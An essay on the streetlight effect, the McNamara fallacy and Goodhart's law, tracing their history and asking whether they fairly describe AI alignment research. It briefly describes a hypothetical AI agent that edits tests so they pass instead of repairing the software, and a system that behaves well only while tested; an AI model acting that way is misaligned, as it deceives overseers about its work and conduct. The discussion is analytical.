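# The streetlight effect and the McNamara fallacy in the history of science as precedents for AI alignment

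## Where the two ideas come from and why they are used against alignment research

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where looking is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The McNamara fallacy is basing decisions only on what can be measured and treating everything else as unimportant or even non-existent. Critics say that research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, makes both mistakes. They argue that alignment researchers work on whatever is easy to study and measure in present systems and neglect the central problem. They also cite historical precedents, including a war that went badly while its statistics looked good and drugs that improved a laboratory reading without helping patients.

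Both names have drifted a good way from what they first meant, and the drift affects how much weight the comparison can bear.

### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect is named after a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but he is looking under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

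Nobody knows who made up the streetlight story. A similar story features Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore. In an undated Persian version, he loses a ring in a dark room of his house and looks for it in the yard, where there is much more light. According to the writer Idries Shah, many Sufis use the story to describe people who look for enlightenment in exotic places, so its moral there is about spiritual life rather than research.

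In English the story spread as a plain joke. In *Joke*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) cited a version from the October 1932 issue of *Boys' Life*, the Boy Scouts' magazine. In that version, a Mr. Snoop is looking for a five-dollar bill that he lost in the next block, and nobody is drunk. The drunk and the policeman appear in a joke dictionary of 1945, where the missing object is a quarter. O'Toole guessed that somebody added the drink later to explain why a grown man would behave like this. He was probably wrong about the order, since there are versions with a drunk from the 1920s. By 1945 the joke had also entered the record of US Senate hearings on science legislation.

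The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the streetlight effect into the theory of method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on how behavioural scientists ought to work. He called it "the principle of the drunkard's search". The word "principle" is a little sarcastic, since it suggests that researchers follow an unstated rule to look where the light is good, whatever they have lost. The same book contains Kaplan's remark that a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. Both describe people who choose a problem to suit the method they have.

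The linguist Noam Chomsky used the joke to describe, rather than criticize, how science normally operates, looking under the lamppost for a key that lies across the street. He added, "It has no other choice." Much of the disagreement over alignment research is about whether researchers are making a mistake, like Kaplan's drunk, or searching in the only place they can, like Chomsky's. Nobody can settle this from the joke alone, because in every version the searcher knows where he lost the thing, and scientists seldom do.

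### Yankelovich and the McNamara fallacy

The term "McNamara fallacy" is newer than "streetlight effect" and, unlike it, has a known author. Robert McNamara was an executive at the Ford Motor Company, briefly its president, and then US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. He was famous in both places for managing by numbers. Daniel Yankelovich, an American opinion researcher who had founded his own marketing and research firm in 1958, described what he called the McNamara fallacy in a speech on 15 October 1971. The speech, "The New Odds", was given to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. His article "Interpreting the New Life Styles" followed in the magazine *Sales Management* on 15 November.

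Yankelovich described the fallacy as four steps people take when they apply McNamara's discipline too literally. First, they measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard what they can't easily measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he thought was artificial and misleading. Third, they presume that what is hard to measure can't be very important, which he called blindness. Fourth, they say that it doesn't exist, which he called suicide.

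The wording varies from copy to copy. The second step usually concerns what people cannot *easily* measure, but Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* omits "easily". The omission matters because Yankelovich spent his career measuring attitudes and values, which are hard but not impossible to measure. Without "easily", the warning would have counted against his own work.

The order of the steps matters when accusing a field of the fallacy. Every field that measures anything has taken the first step, and Yankelovich sees nothing wrong with that step alone. A list of benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems) shows only that alignment research has taken it too. To show that alignment research commits the fallacy, a critic has to find people in it who disregard what they cannot easily measure, or who have come to believe that it hardly matters.

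Writers who quote the four steps often wrongly credit a 1972 report called "Corporate Priorities: A continuing study of the new demands on business", as Stavrow does in the blog post *The McNamara Fallacy*. The report may well have repeated the passage, but Yankelovich had already spoken the words the year before. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits the management writer Charles Handy with popularising the phrase in his 1994 book *The Empty Raincoat* (Kelleher dates it to 1984). The idea itself is older than Yankelovich's speech. In 1970 the historian David Hackett Fischer described a "quantitative fallacy", the belief that facts matter in proportion to how easily they can be counted.

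Many people who now use the phrase mistakenly take it to be about the Vietnam War. For example, *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, a 2024 paper on clearing mines and booby traps, links the coining of the term to faulty military metrics such as body counts, the tallies of enemy dead that American commanders took as a sign of progress. People also often claim that Yankelovich blamed the fallacy for the American defeat. He is very unlikely to have said so in October 1971, when American troops were still in Vietnam and Saigon was three and a half years from falling.

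What he did say suggests he mostly had business in mind. In the lines that introduce the name, Yankelovich granted that people had justly celebrated McNamara's method "in business and in government", but said its weakness now threatened "many aspects of American life, including marketing". The occasion supports this reading, since *The Meaning of Marketing* (Zornow, 1971) is a speech that the president of Kodak gave to the same club on the same day. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972), an article on the ethics of marketing, cites a Yankelovich speech to the club, very probably this one, for the finding that public confidence in business to balance profit against service to the public had fallen from an average of 56 per cent in the years up to 1969 to 29 per cent in 1970. A sales manager who looked only at sales figures would miss this decline, though surveys had measured it. Yankelovich,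 who sold surveys himself, was not telling his audience to give up on numbers.

The name may have come from Ford. A comment on the newsletter Sketchplanations links to a scan of the *Sales Management* article and reports that Yankelovich drew the fallacy from his work with the company in McNamara's time, not from the conduct of the war. A newsletter comment is weak evidence, but the dates allow it, since McNamara stayed at Ford until the end of 1960. Yankelovich may still have had the war in mind. For McNamara, "government" meant the Pentagon, and a New York audience in 1971 would have understood the reference. But the article's subject was marketing, and Vietnam was at most an example.

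The phrase "McNamara fallacy" began as a warning to marketing people about a tendency, not as a finding about Vietnam. This matters because a finding about the war would have given anyone who applied the phrase to a new field at least one solid precedent. Historians have to determine from the record of the war whether the tendency explains what happened in Vietnam.

### Targets, proxies and alignment

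Both ideas are about the gap between a target, which is what a field or organisation ultimately wants to know or achieve, and a proxy, which is something easier to measure or study that stands in for the target. For example, the h-index is a proxy for the value of a scientist's work. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed this score, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a scientist's papers have at least *h* citations each. Someone with twenty papers, each cited twenty times, scores 20, while someone with a single paper cited five thousand times scores 1, even if that paper founded a new field.

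According to *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), Hirsch chose the h-index largely because the data were available. He could calculate it by sorting a scientist's papers by citations in an existing database. The paper also discusses self-reported diet data, which nutrition researchers can collect easily, although the reports are inaccurate and easy to falsify. It traces the failures of metrics to four causes. Suitable data may be hard to find. The metric may track the goal only loosely. People may misuse that loose connection and create perverse incentives, a problem related to what economists call Goodhart's law. Finally, the goal itself may be unclear or make no sense, which is easy to overlook because the metric can still be very precise.

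A proxy can also be something other than a number. A mouse can stand in for a patient, or a set of equations for an economy. In alignment research, a current language model often stands in for a more powerful system that does not exist yet.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair some software so that it passes its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. Every test now passes, but the software is still broken. The agent may have been able to repair the software, but it pursued the proxy, passing tests, instead of the programmer's target, working software.

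Prosaic alignment is alignment research on current machine-learning methods, on the assumption that developers will build advanced AI with similar ones. The researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term in 2016. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The predicted score is a proxy for the rater's judgement, which is itself a proxy for what people want. This method works tolerably well for everyday questions.

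When critics speak of the hard parts of alignment, they chiefly mean the problems that arise when a system exceeds people's ability to check it. Human feedback depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A rater can check a summary of a news article against the article. But given a million lines of code, or an economic plan that will take ten years to show its effects, the same rater can judge only whether it looks good, so training on those judgements rewards looking good. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, so a pass would reveal little about its later conduct. Most branches of engineering have corrected their early mistakes by trial and error, but that doesn't help if a failure is irrecoverable. The critics worry that experiments on weaker systems, where a person can usually find the right answer in some other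 way, may never meet these conditions, which is why John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, accuses the field of streetlighting.

Researchers who do prosaic work have a reply much like Chomsky's. Present systems are the only ones anyone can experiment on, and if future systems resemble them, some of what researchers learn now should carry over. Neither side can yet check its view against the systems in dispute, so the critics cite other fields, where the outcome is known. They say that people there also relied on a convenient proxy, lost sight of the target and suffered for it.

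Stated that way, the inference is weak. A bridge collapse proves that bridges can collapse, but an engineer can't use it to estimate the odds for the next bridge, and one who had heard only about collapses would probably put those odds much too high. The history of science includes failures, but it also includes convenient proxies that served their fields well for decades. A precedent shows that something can happen, and more is needed before it supports a prediction about another field.

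## Four errors that share the two names

People use "streetlight effect" and "McNamara fallacy" for at least four different errors. Strictly, the streetlight effect is choosing an easier problem than the one that matters, and the McNamara fallacy is ignoring whatever is not measured. People also use the names for pushing a proxy so hard that it no longer tracks the target, which falls under Goodhart's law, and for forgetting that the proxy is only a proxy, which accounting researchers call "surrogation". The errors often occur together, but each can occur alone.

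### Choosing the easier problem

A researcher makes this error by choosing a problem because it is easy, when a harder one would have done more for the target even after allowing for its greater risk of failure. A modest problem is often the better choice because someone can solve it, so a critic has to show that a better problem was available at the time and that the researcher passed it over because it was hard. The best evidence is an admission, such as the drunk's in the joke when he says he lost his keys in the park.

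A doctoral student might think the most important question about sleep is why animals need it at all, but write her thesis on how long caffeine delays it, because she can finish that in three years. She hasn't left anything out of her data, nobody is gaming her measurements, and she knows caffeine is not the most important question. The choice may even be sensible for her career. It is an error only if the goal is to understand sleep, and only if she had a real chance of making progress on the larger question.

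Cases this clean are rare in real science, because people tend to decide that whatever they work on is what matters. *Reductionism and Proxy Failure* (Sadri and Paknezhad, 2024) discusses researchers in neuroscience and drug discovery who reduce a phenomenon to some of its lower-level components and gradually shift their focus to those components. After a few years, it is hard to tell whether they study a component because it is convenient or have forgotten that it was only a component.

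### Ignoring what is not measured

Someone commits the McNamara fallacy when they leave something out of a decision because they have no number for it, even though they had reason to think it important. Suppose a planner has to decide whether to build a bypass through a valley. She weighs the minutes drivers would save against the cost, but leaves out the valley's beauty because she can't put a figure on it. Her count of minutes may be accurate, and it isn't a proxy for anything else, since drivers want to save time for its own sake. This error therefore doesn't require a proxy, unlike the two that follow.

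A blank in the planner's spreadsheet is weak evidence against her. She may have thought about the valley and decided that the bypass was worth it. The charge is justified if she knew that people cared about the valley (their letters are in the file, say) and giving it any reasonable weight would have changed the decision.

### Optimising a proxy until it comes apart from the target

In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began paying rat catchers for every dead rat. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) retell what happened next in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. The catchers brought in more and more corpses, but the number of rats underground seemed no smaller. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials began paying one cent per tail instead and let all residents take part. Thousands of tails came in, but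 then people noticed tailless rats running about the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents had started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now-worthless rats and the rat population surged.

Tails stopped being a reliable measure of dead rats once tails were worth money. The officials had not picked an easier problem, since they wanted fewer rats and paid for dead ones, and nothing suggests that they confused tails with pest control.

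*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that "causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between a proxy and the goal behind it. To show that one has occurred, a critic needs to know how well the proxy tracked the goal before and after optimisation. That takes independent evidence about the goal, such as the tailless rats. If the proxy never tracked the goal, it was a bad measure from the start, and optimisation did not cause the problem.

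### The four variants of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which differ greatly in how much damage they do.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. To see the size of the effect, suppose that a club gives players a test in which

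score = value + noise.

Value and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance 1. How good should the club expect a player who scores 4 to be? Value and noise have the same distribution, so neither is likelier than the other to have produced the 4, and on average each contributes half. The player's expected value is 2. More generally,

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of noise).

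If the test's noise had only a quarter of the variance of value, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the same player's expected value would be 3.2.

The club will be disappointed in its new player by 2 points on average, but it was still right to hire him. A player who scores 6 has an expected value of 3, so players with higher scores are still better on average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that only an exact measure avoids this gap. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the variances can correct for it, in this case by halving the scores.

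This comfort depends on the noise being normally distributed. If a clerical error adds 100 points to one score in a thousand, the players at the top of the list will be the ones with the errors, and they will be no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works out the general case. With normal noise, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous merit, and among the top scores a higher score tends to mean a lower value.

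*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Height helps basketball players over the range that coaches usually see, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In some cases the relationship was always more complicated than the rule people fitted to it, but the difference was too small to notice in the ordinary range. In others the relationship changes at a boundary, as when a wind gauge starts to read low in winds stronger than it was designed for. This kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because nothing in the ordinary range shows signs of it.

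*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene, not just select. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises their scores without teaching them anything. Drilling pupils in exam technique is more innocent, but it makes their marks on one test a worse predictor of how they would do on another. The error can occur even when the person intervening understands the system. Someone who understands the wind in a valley perfectly may still build enough windmills there to slow it so much that the old readings no longer apply.

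*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people or systems with goals of their own. In the cobra effect, authorities offer a reward and people find an easier way to earn it than the intended one. The effect is named after a colonial bounty on cobras in India that may never have existed; the Hanoi scheme is a better documented example. An adversary can also act without being offered a reward. If I know that a club hires on test scores, I can attach my own aims to whatever produces noise in the scores, and the harder the club selects, the more it selects for my aims too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) later applied the same categories to AI training, but its experiments left out the adversarial kind because the models of the time were too weak for it.

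### A general account of proxy failure

John and colleagues propose that all of this is one phenomenon, which they call proxy failure, and that it occurs in brains and ecosystems as well as governments. In their account, a "regulator" with a goal rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the people handing in rat tails were the agents. In sexual selection, peahens are the regulator, peacocks are the agents, and plumage is the proxy.

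A proxy comes under pressure to fail when agents face consequences that depend on it and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do little for the goal. The regulator hopes to encourage actions that help both the proxy and the goal, but agents drift towards those that help only the proxy, which often take less effort. This can happen without anyone intending it, because blind selection will also favour those actions, given enough time and variation.

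The pressure doesn't always make a proxy diverge from the goal. A proxy may have such a direct causal link to the goal that agents can't fake it. It may also inflate but stay informative, as school grades can if everyone's rise together. John and colleagues also argue that a proxy can diverge less when the regulator is itself under pressure, such as a firm that can go bankrupt. They concede that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that complexity makes failure more likely.

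A commentary published with the article objects that people's rules of thumb also rely on proxies but don't fail through feedback. A cricketer can judge where a ball will land by watching its angle, and the ball doesn't change course in response. The commentary suggests that rules of thumb are safe because the regulator and the agents want the same thing. I think the objection limits the theory without refuting it, since selection can exploit a proxy even when no agent wants anything. The objection still matters for science, because a mouse has no stake in whether a drug looks promising. Any pressure on the proxy comes from the people testing the drug, who need publications or a product.

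The account is also less general than it looks. It lists the McNamara fallacy as a case of proxy failure, with body counts as the proxy and soldiers as the agents who game it. But nobody games a proxy in Yankelovich's four steps. His decision-maker, like the planner with her bypass, can go wrong even when the figures are honest.

### Forgetting that the proxy is a proxy

A manager who wants happy customers may survey them and soon start trying to raise the survey score, even by pestering people for a ten. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) called it surrogation when managers act as though a measure were the thing it represents. Their explanation draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who found that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing.

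If that is right, paying managers on a single measure of a strategy should encourage the confusion, and paying them on several should reduce it, since several measures can't all be the strategy. Choi and colleagues compared the two kinds of pay in two experiments, and the results supported both predictions. The tendency to chase the measure persisted when participants had no incentive to raise it, and even when raising it cost them money, so deliberate pursuit of pay doesn't explain it.

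Later experiments tested what increases or reduces surrogation. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, had 80 online workers read a business case and make decisions as managers. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Whether the case described a controlling or a flexible company made no significant difference, though a study with 80 people across four conditions could easily have missed a modest effect. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in a follow-up titled *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogate less if they helped to choose the strategy, and that discussing it without choosing did not have the same effect.

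The best test for surrogation is a choice in which the proxy and the target conflict and the person gains nothing by following the proxy. Someone who follows it anyway has probably forgotten what the proxy was for. Surrogation can be harmless. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), by Tayler and Michael Harris, mentions a factory that measures the quality of ball bearings by whether they are 10 millimetres across, to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A production manager who thinks quality simply *is* the diameter will go on making good bearings, at least until customers want something else from the bearings.

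The same article's main example is less convincing. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened 3.5 million accounts without their customers' consent to meet a target for products per customer. Harris and Tayler say that the bank had confused this number with its real strategy, building long-term relationships. Some executives may have confused the two, but employees who open accounts in secret can hardly believe they are building a relationship, and those under investigation most often blamed pressure from above. Managers thought it acceptable to sell ten low-quality accounts to get one good one, so they too could tell the difference. This looks mostly like adversarial Goodhart, with surrogation playing at most a part.

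### Why the distinction matters

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. If Wells Fargo's staff had merely lost sight of the strategy, reminding them of it might have been enough. If they were gaming a quota, the bank had to remove the quota, which it did by abolishing its sales goals and no longer paying staff for cross-selling. The bank also began to judge itself by at least a dozen measures, which makes more sense as a remedy for surrogation.

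Neither change would help the student with the caffeine thesis, who needs more time or a braver supervisor. The planner wouldn't benefit either, because he needs to visit the valley, or at least listen to people who have. A remedy for one error can even make another worse. Using a dozen measures may stop managers from mistaking any one of them for the strategy, but it may also persuade them that they are now measuring everything important.

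For the same reason, a historical case of one error is weak evidence about another. It is still some evidence, because one error can lead to another. Researchers may take up an easy problem for good reasons, start to reward each other for their scores on it, and eventually forget why they chose it. But someone who argues from a precedent has to show that the new field has gone through those steps too. The Hanoi bounty is good evidence that people will produce whatever earns a reward. It is very weak evidence that alignment researchers are working on the wrong problem, because the officials in Hanoi were working on the right one.

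## When searching where it is easy to look is a mistake

The drunk may have been right to start under the lamp. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that his keys are there and an 80 per cent chance that they are in the park. If they are under the lamp, a one-minute look there will find them 90 per cent of the time. If they are in the dark park, a one-minute look there will find them only 5 per cent of the time.

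The chance that he finds the keys by looking once in a place is the chance that they are there multiplied by the chance that he notices them if they are. Under the lamp this is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and in the park it is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. So he should look under the lamp first, even though the keys are four times as likely to be in the park.

Now suppose he looks under the lamp and doesn't find the keys. Either he missed them there, which had a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or they are in the park, which had a probability of 0.8. The chance that they are under the lamp is now 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4 per cent. A second look there would succeed with probability 0.022, compared with 0.049 for a look in the park, so he should search the park next.

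It makes sense for the man to look for his keys under the lamp first, but staying there is a mistake. If he spends ten minutes under the lamp, his chance of finding them is about 20 per cent. If he spends all ten in the park, it is 32 per cent. If he spends one minute under the lamp and nine in the park, it is 48 per cent.

The general rule is to look next wherever the chance of success per minute of searching is highest, after updating for all the failures so far. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits it to Blackwell and, independently, to Black in 1965. Under this rule, the drunk should look under the lamp once more after sixteen failures in the park, because by then the chance that he missed the keys there the first time is high enough to justify it.

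The rule depends on the searcher's beliefs, which may be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) therefore distinguishes the two probabilities in its title. Some false beliefs do little harm. If the drunk starts out 90 per cent sure that the keys are under the lamp, he should still leave after three failures. It is worse if he also misjudges the light. If he thinks a look under the lamp would find keys that are there only 10 per cent of the time, he learns very little from each failure, and the same rule keeps him there for 28 looks. Scientists are often in this position, because they can always blame a failure on the experiment rather than the hypothesis.

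He could also fetch a torch. Suppose this takes five minutes and raises his chance of spotting keys in the park from 5 to 50 per cent per look. One look under the lamp, five minutes fetching the torch and four looks in the park would give him a 93 per cent chance of success in ten minutes. But he can't find the keys while he is fetching the torch, so if he has to give up after six minutes, his chance is 18 per cent, against 36 per cent if he had gone straight from the lamp to the park. A searcher who only compares the next look with the one after will never fetch the torch, and neither will a researcher whose grant ends too soon for it to help.

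### Why a decent result can stop a search

It is hard to see why a sensible person would stay under the lamp in this example, since he alone bears the loss. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, working paper, 2024, revised 2025) offers an explanation for groups. In its model, rational people stop searching because the light shows them something fairly good.

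Agents, who could be scientists or firms, choose among projects of unknown value. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff (*L*, *M* or *H*), with probabilities *l*, *m* and *h* that everyone knows. There are two periods and at least as many agents as projects. In the first period the agents choose in turn, seeing which projects others have picked but not what those projects are worth. At the end of the period everyone learns the value of every project that anyone tried. In the second period they choose again, and each agent earns the sum of the two payoffs. Agents on the same project each receive its full value. If an agent tries a bad project alone, only that agent gets the low payoff, but everyone learns from the result.

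If nobody knows anything at the start, all the projects look equally good, and the agents spread out over them to learn as much as possible. In the second period they all move to the best one. Now suppose that before the game begins, everyone learns that one particular project is medium. An agent can take it in both periods and earn 2*M*. Trying an unknown project instead costs, on average, the difference between *M* and the payoff of a random project. The agent gains from this only if the project turns out to be high, and then only in the second period. So everyone stays with the known project if

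*M* − (*lL* + *mM* + *hH*) > *h*(*H* − *M*).

This is the first condition, and it makes *M* good enough to tempt each agent. The second condition makes the temptation bad for the group. With *A* projects, it is

2*M* < (*lL* + *mM* + *hH*) + *l*ᴬ*L* + [(1 − *h*)ᴬ − *l*ᴬ]*M* + [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴬ]*H*.

The right-hand side is what each agent expects to get without the information, from a random project in the first period and the best of *A* projects in the second. In the second part, *l*ᴬ is the chance that all the projects are low and (1 − *h*)ᴬ is the chance that none is high.

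In an example with five agents and five projects, each project has a 0.6 chance of paying 0, a 0.3 chance of paying 4 and a 0.1 chance of paying 10. Both conditions hold because the medium payoff *M*, here 4, is between 2.5 and about 4.29. Without information, each agent expects to earn 2.2 in the first period and about 6.15 in the second, or 8.35 in total, and the group has a 41 per cent chance of finding a high-value project. If the agents know of a medium project, they all choose it in both periods, so each earns 8 and the group has no chance of finding a high-value project.

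An agent who explores gives up 4 − 2.2 = 1.8 in the first period for a 10 per cent chance of earning 6 more in the second, which is worth 0.6 to her. That chance is also worth 0.6 to each of the other four agents, so the group would gain 3 from her giving up 1.8. She stays put because most of the benefit would go to other people.

Comparing 8.35 with 8 slightly misstates the harm, because learning that one project is only medium also leaves one fewer project that could be high-value. It would be fairer to hold the projects fixed and compare how well agents would do with and without knowing about one of them.

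| Value of the project in question | Expected payoff if they know | Expected payoff if they don't | Chance of finding a high-value project if they know | Same chance if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.75 | 7.31 | 34% | 34% |
| Medium | 8.00 | 8.62 | 0% | 34% |
| High | 20.00 | 13.76 | 100% | 100% |

Information about a project does harm only when the project has medium value. If the project has low value, the information helps a little, because nobody wastes a turn on that project and everyone still explores the rest. Information about a high-value project helps a lot, because there is nothing better left to find.

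The result depends on how common high-value projects are. If they are very rare, exploring loses more than it gains even for the group, and settling for the medium project is the right decision. If they are common, each agent has enough reason to look for one. The result also depends on the two-period limit. If an agent in this example had four later periods in which to benefit from a discovery, exploring would gain her 2.4 and still lose her only 1.8, so she would explore even if nobody else did. The model therefore fits people who need results soon better than people who can wait.

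### The experiment

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 180 participants, run from Vienna in December 2024. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60 per cent chance of holding a topaz, a 20 per cent chance of holding a ruby and a 20 per cent chance of holding a diamond, which was always worth the most. In some rounds the players began with no information, and in others they could see what one mountain contained.

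When that mountain held a ruby, the group's payoff was about 5 per cent lower than with no information. In rounds that had a diamond, the best gem, the group was 56 per cent less likely to find it than uninformed groups, which always did. Seeing the ruby raised the group's earnings in the first period but cut them by more in the second, so anyone who had judged the players halfway through would have thought the information was helping.

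As the model predicts, seeing a topaz made no significant difference and seeing a diamond raised payoffs a lot. But seeing a ruby discouraged exploration less than predicted. Players still explored 45 per cent of the other mountains, where the model predicts none, and they found the diamond almost half the time. More risk-averse players were more likely to settle for the ruby.

In other rounds the players competed. When only the first three to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, seeing a ruby no longer lowered payoffs. It still reduced the chance of finding the diamond by about 24 percentage points, though that estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 90 usable rounds. When only the first player could earn anything, the effect disappeared. The design almost guarantees this, since five players who can't share a mountain have to spread out over all five. Science is usually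 closer to the version without competition. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that projects that come second to a finding still get about 79 per cent as many citations as those that come first.

### Genes and diseases

The same paper looks for the effect in research on the genetic causes of disease. It opens with Tangier disease, a rare condition in which HDL cholesterol is extremely low. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. The cause is mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which they identified only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak candidate genes. Researchers searched more widely and had found the cause by 1991, even though the two diseases received a similar number of papers.

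Two diseases are too few to establish a pattern, so Hoelzemann and colleagues turned to DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called a link low-value if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium-value up to the 90th and high-value above that. Then they compared diseases whose best gene before 2000 was medium-value with diseases that had only low-value genes. According to the paper's introduction, in a sample of 3,864 diseases, those with a medium-value gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards, and their breakthroughs came 2.8 years later on average.

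The paper's main table, based on a dataset of 5,519 diseases, gives smaller effects of about 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. The larger figures match the paper's results for diseases with more than 25 publications. Among all diseases with more than five publications, the difference in breakthroughs shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a disease might yield only medium-value genes early on if it is harder to understand. To get around this, the economists relied on the fact that researchers can study a human gene more cheaply, and tend to study it earlier, if mice have a counterpart. In some diseases, more of these convenient genes happen to be medium-value, so researchers should be more likely to find a medium-value gene first because of convenience rather than the disease itself. The economists used the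 share of medium-value genes among the convenient ones as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that is supposed to affect the outcome only through the early discovery. With this instrument, the estimated effect grows to 60 percentage points and 16 years.

Those numbers are too large to take at face value. The comparison group includes diseases that already had a high-value gene by 2000, which made up well over half the dataset and naturally did better. The instrument may also affect the outcome directly. If more of a disease's convenient genes are medium-value, fewer can be high-value, so there may be less to find. The scores also partly reflect past attention, because DisGeNET's scoring counts rodent evidence and the number of papers on a link, so a gene that nobody has studied can't score well, however important it is.

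The estimated loss of breakthroughs is fragile in other ways too. It becomes small and statistically insignificant if the early period ends in 1995, or if a breakthrough has to score above the 95th percentile. Among diseases that did have a breakthrough by 2019, the delay is about nine months and could be due to chance. The evidence that the search narrows is much stronger. After researchers find a medium-value gene, each paper on the disease examines fewer new genes, and this result holds up under nearly all the study's checks. It doesn't measure how much researchers miss by searching less.

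The data on competition are weaker than they look. Breakthroughs drop by an estimated 17 points among the diseases with the fewest researchers and by 4 among those with the most, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true drop there could also be 17 points. The estimated delay is more than two years in both groups.

### Neglected genes and missing torches

Biologists noticed the narrow search long before economists modelled it. In 2011, Aled Edwards of the University of Toronto and colleagues complained in a *Nature* comment, *Too many roads not taken*, that most protein research still dealt with proteins known before the human genome was mapped. A longer companion paper, *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011), counted citations to the 518 human kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets. Up to 2002, the 50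 most popular kinases received 84 per cent of the citations. The same 50 still received 77 per cent from 2003 to 2008 and 74 per cent in 2009, although the whole family had been identified by then.

The paper's best evidence concerns research tools. In the mid-1990s, biologists discovered about 30 new nuclear receptors, proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. All of them looked like promising drug targets, and nobody yet knew what they did. Companies tried to make chemical probes, molecules that switch a particular receptor on or off, for the whole family, but succeeded with only some receptors. By 2009, all 19 of the most-cited receptors had a good probe, compared with 2 of the other 29. Isserlin and colleagues concede they can't separate cause from correlation. Companies may well have sold probes for the receptors people already wanted to study. Still, interest in a receptor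 tended to rise around the time its probe came out, and over the longer run probes predicted attention better than links to disease did.

Nobody makes these tools for every protein because, Edwards told The Scientist, they have no commercial value and are hard to justify to funders. Funders want to know why a protein is important, which nobody can tell them until somebody has studied it. This is the problem of the agent who won't explore, because whoever makes a tool pays for it and everyone else gets to use it.

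Later work confirmed the pattern for the whole genome. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16 per cent of genes on which scientists had reported by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015, and that 27 per cent of genes had never been the focus of a paper. A computer model could predict fairly well how much scientists had published on a gene from basic properties such as its length and how much of its product a cell makes. Adding how much they had published on the gene's counterparts in mice, flies and other laboratory species made the predictions almost perfect.

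Some of this concentration is reasonable, and spreading effort evenly over all genes would also be a mistake. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show signs of importance, such as doing harm when broken, but they get about thirteen times as much attention. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found that little-studied genes tend to have evolved more recently, to be less active and to be active in fewer tissues. Such genes are harder to study in ordinary laboratory animals, and some may matter less. In terms of the drunk's search, the keys may be both less likely to be there and harder to spot.

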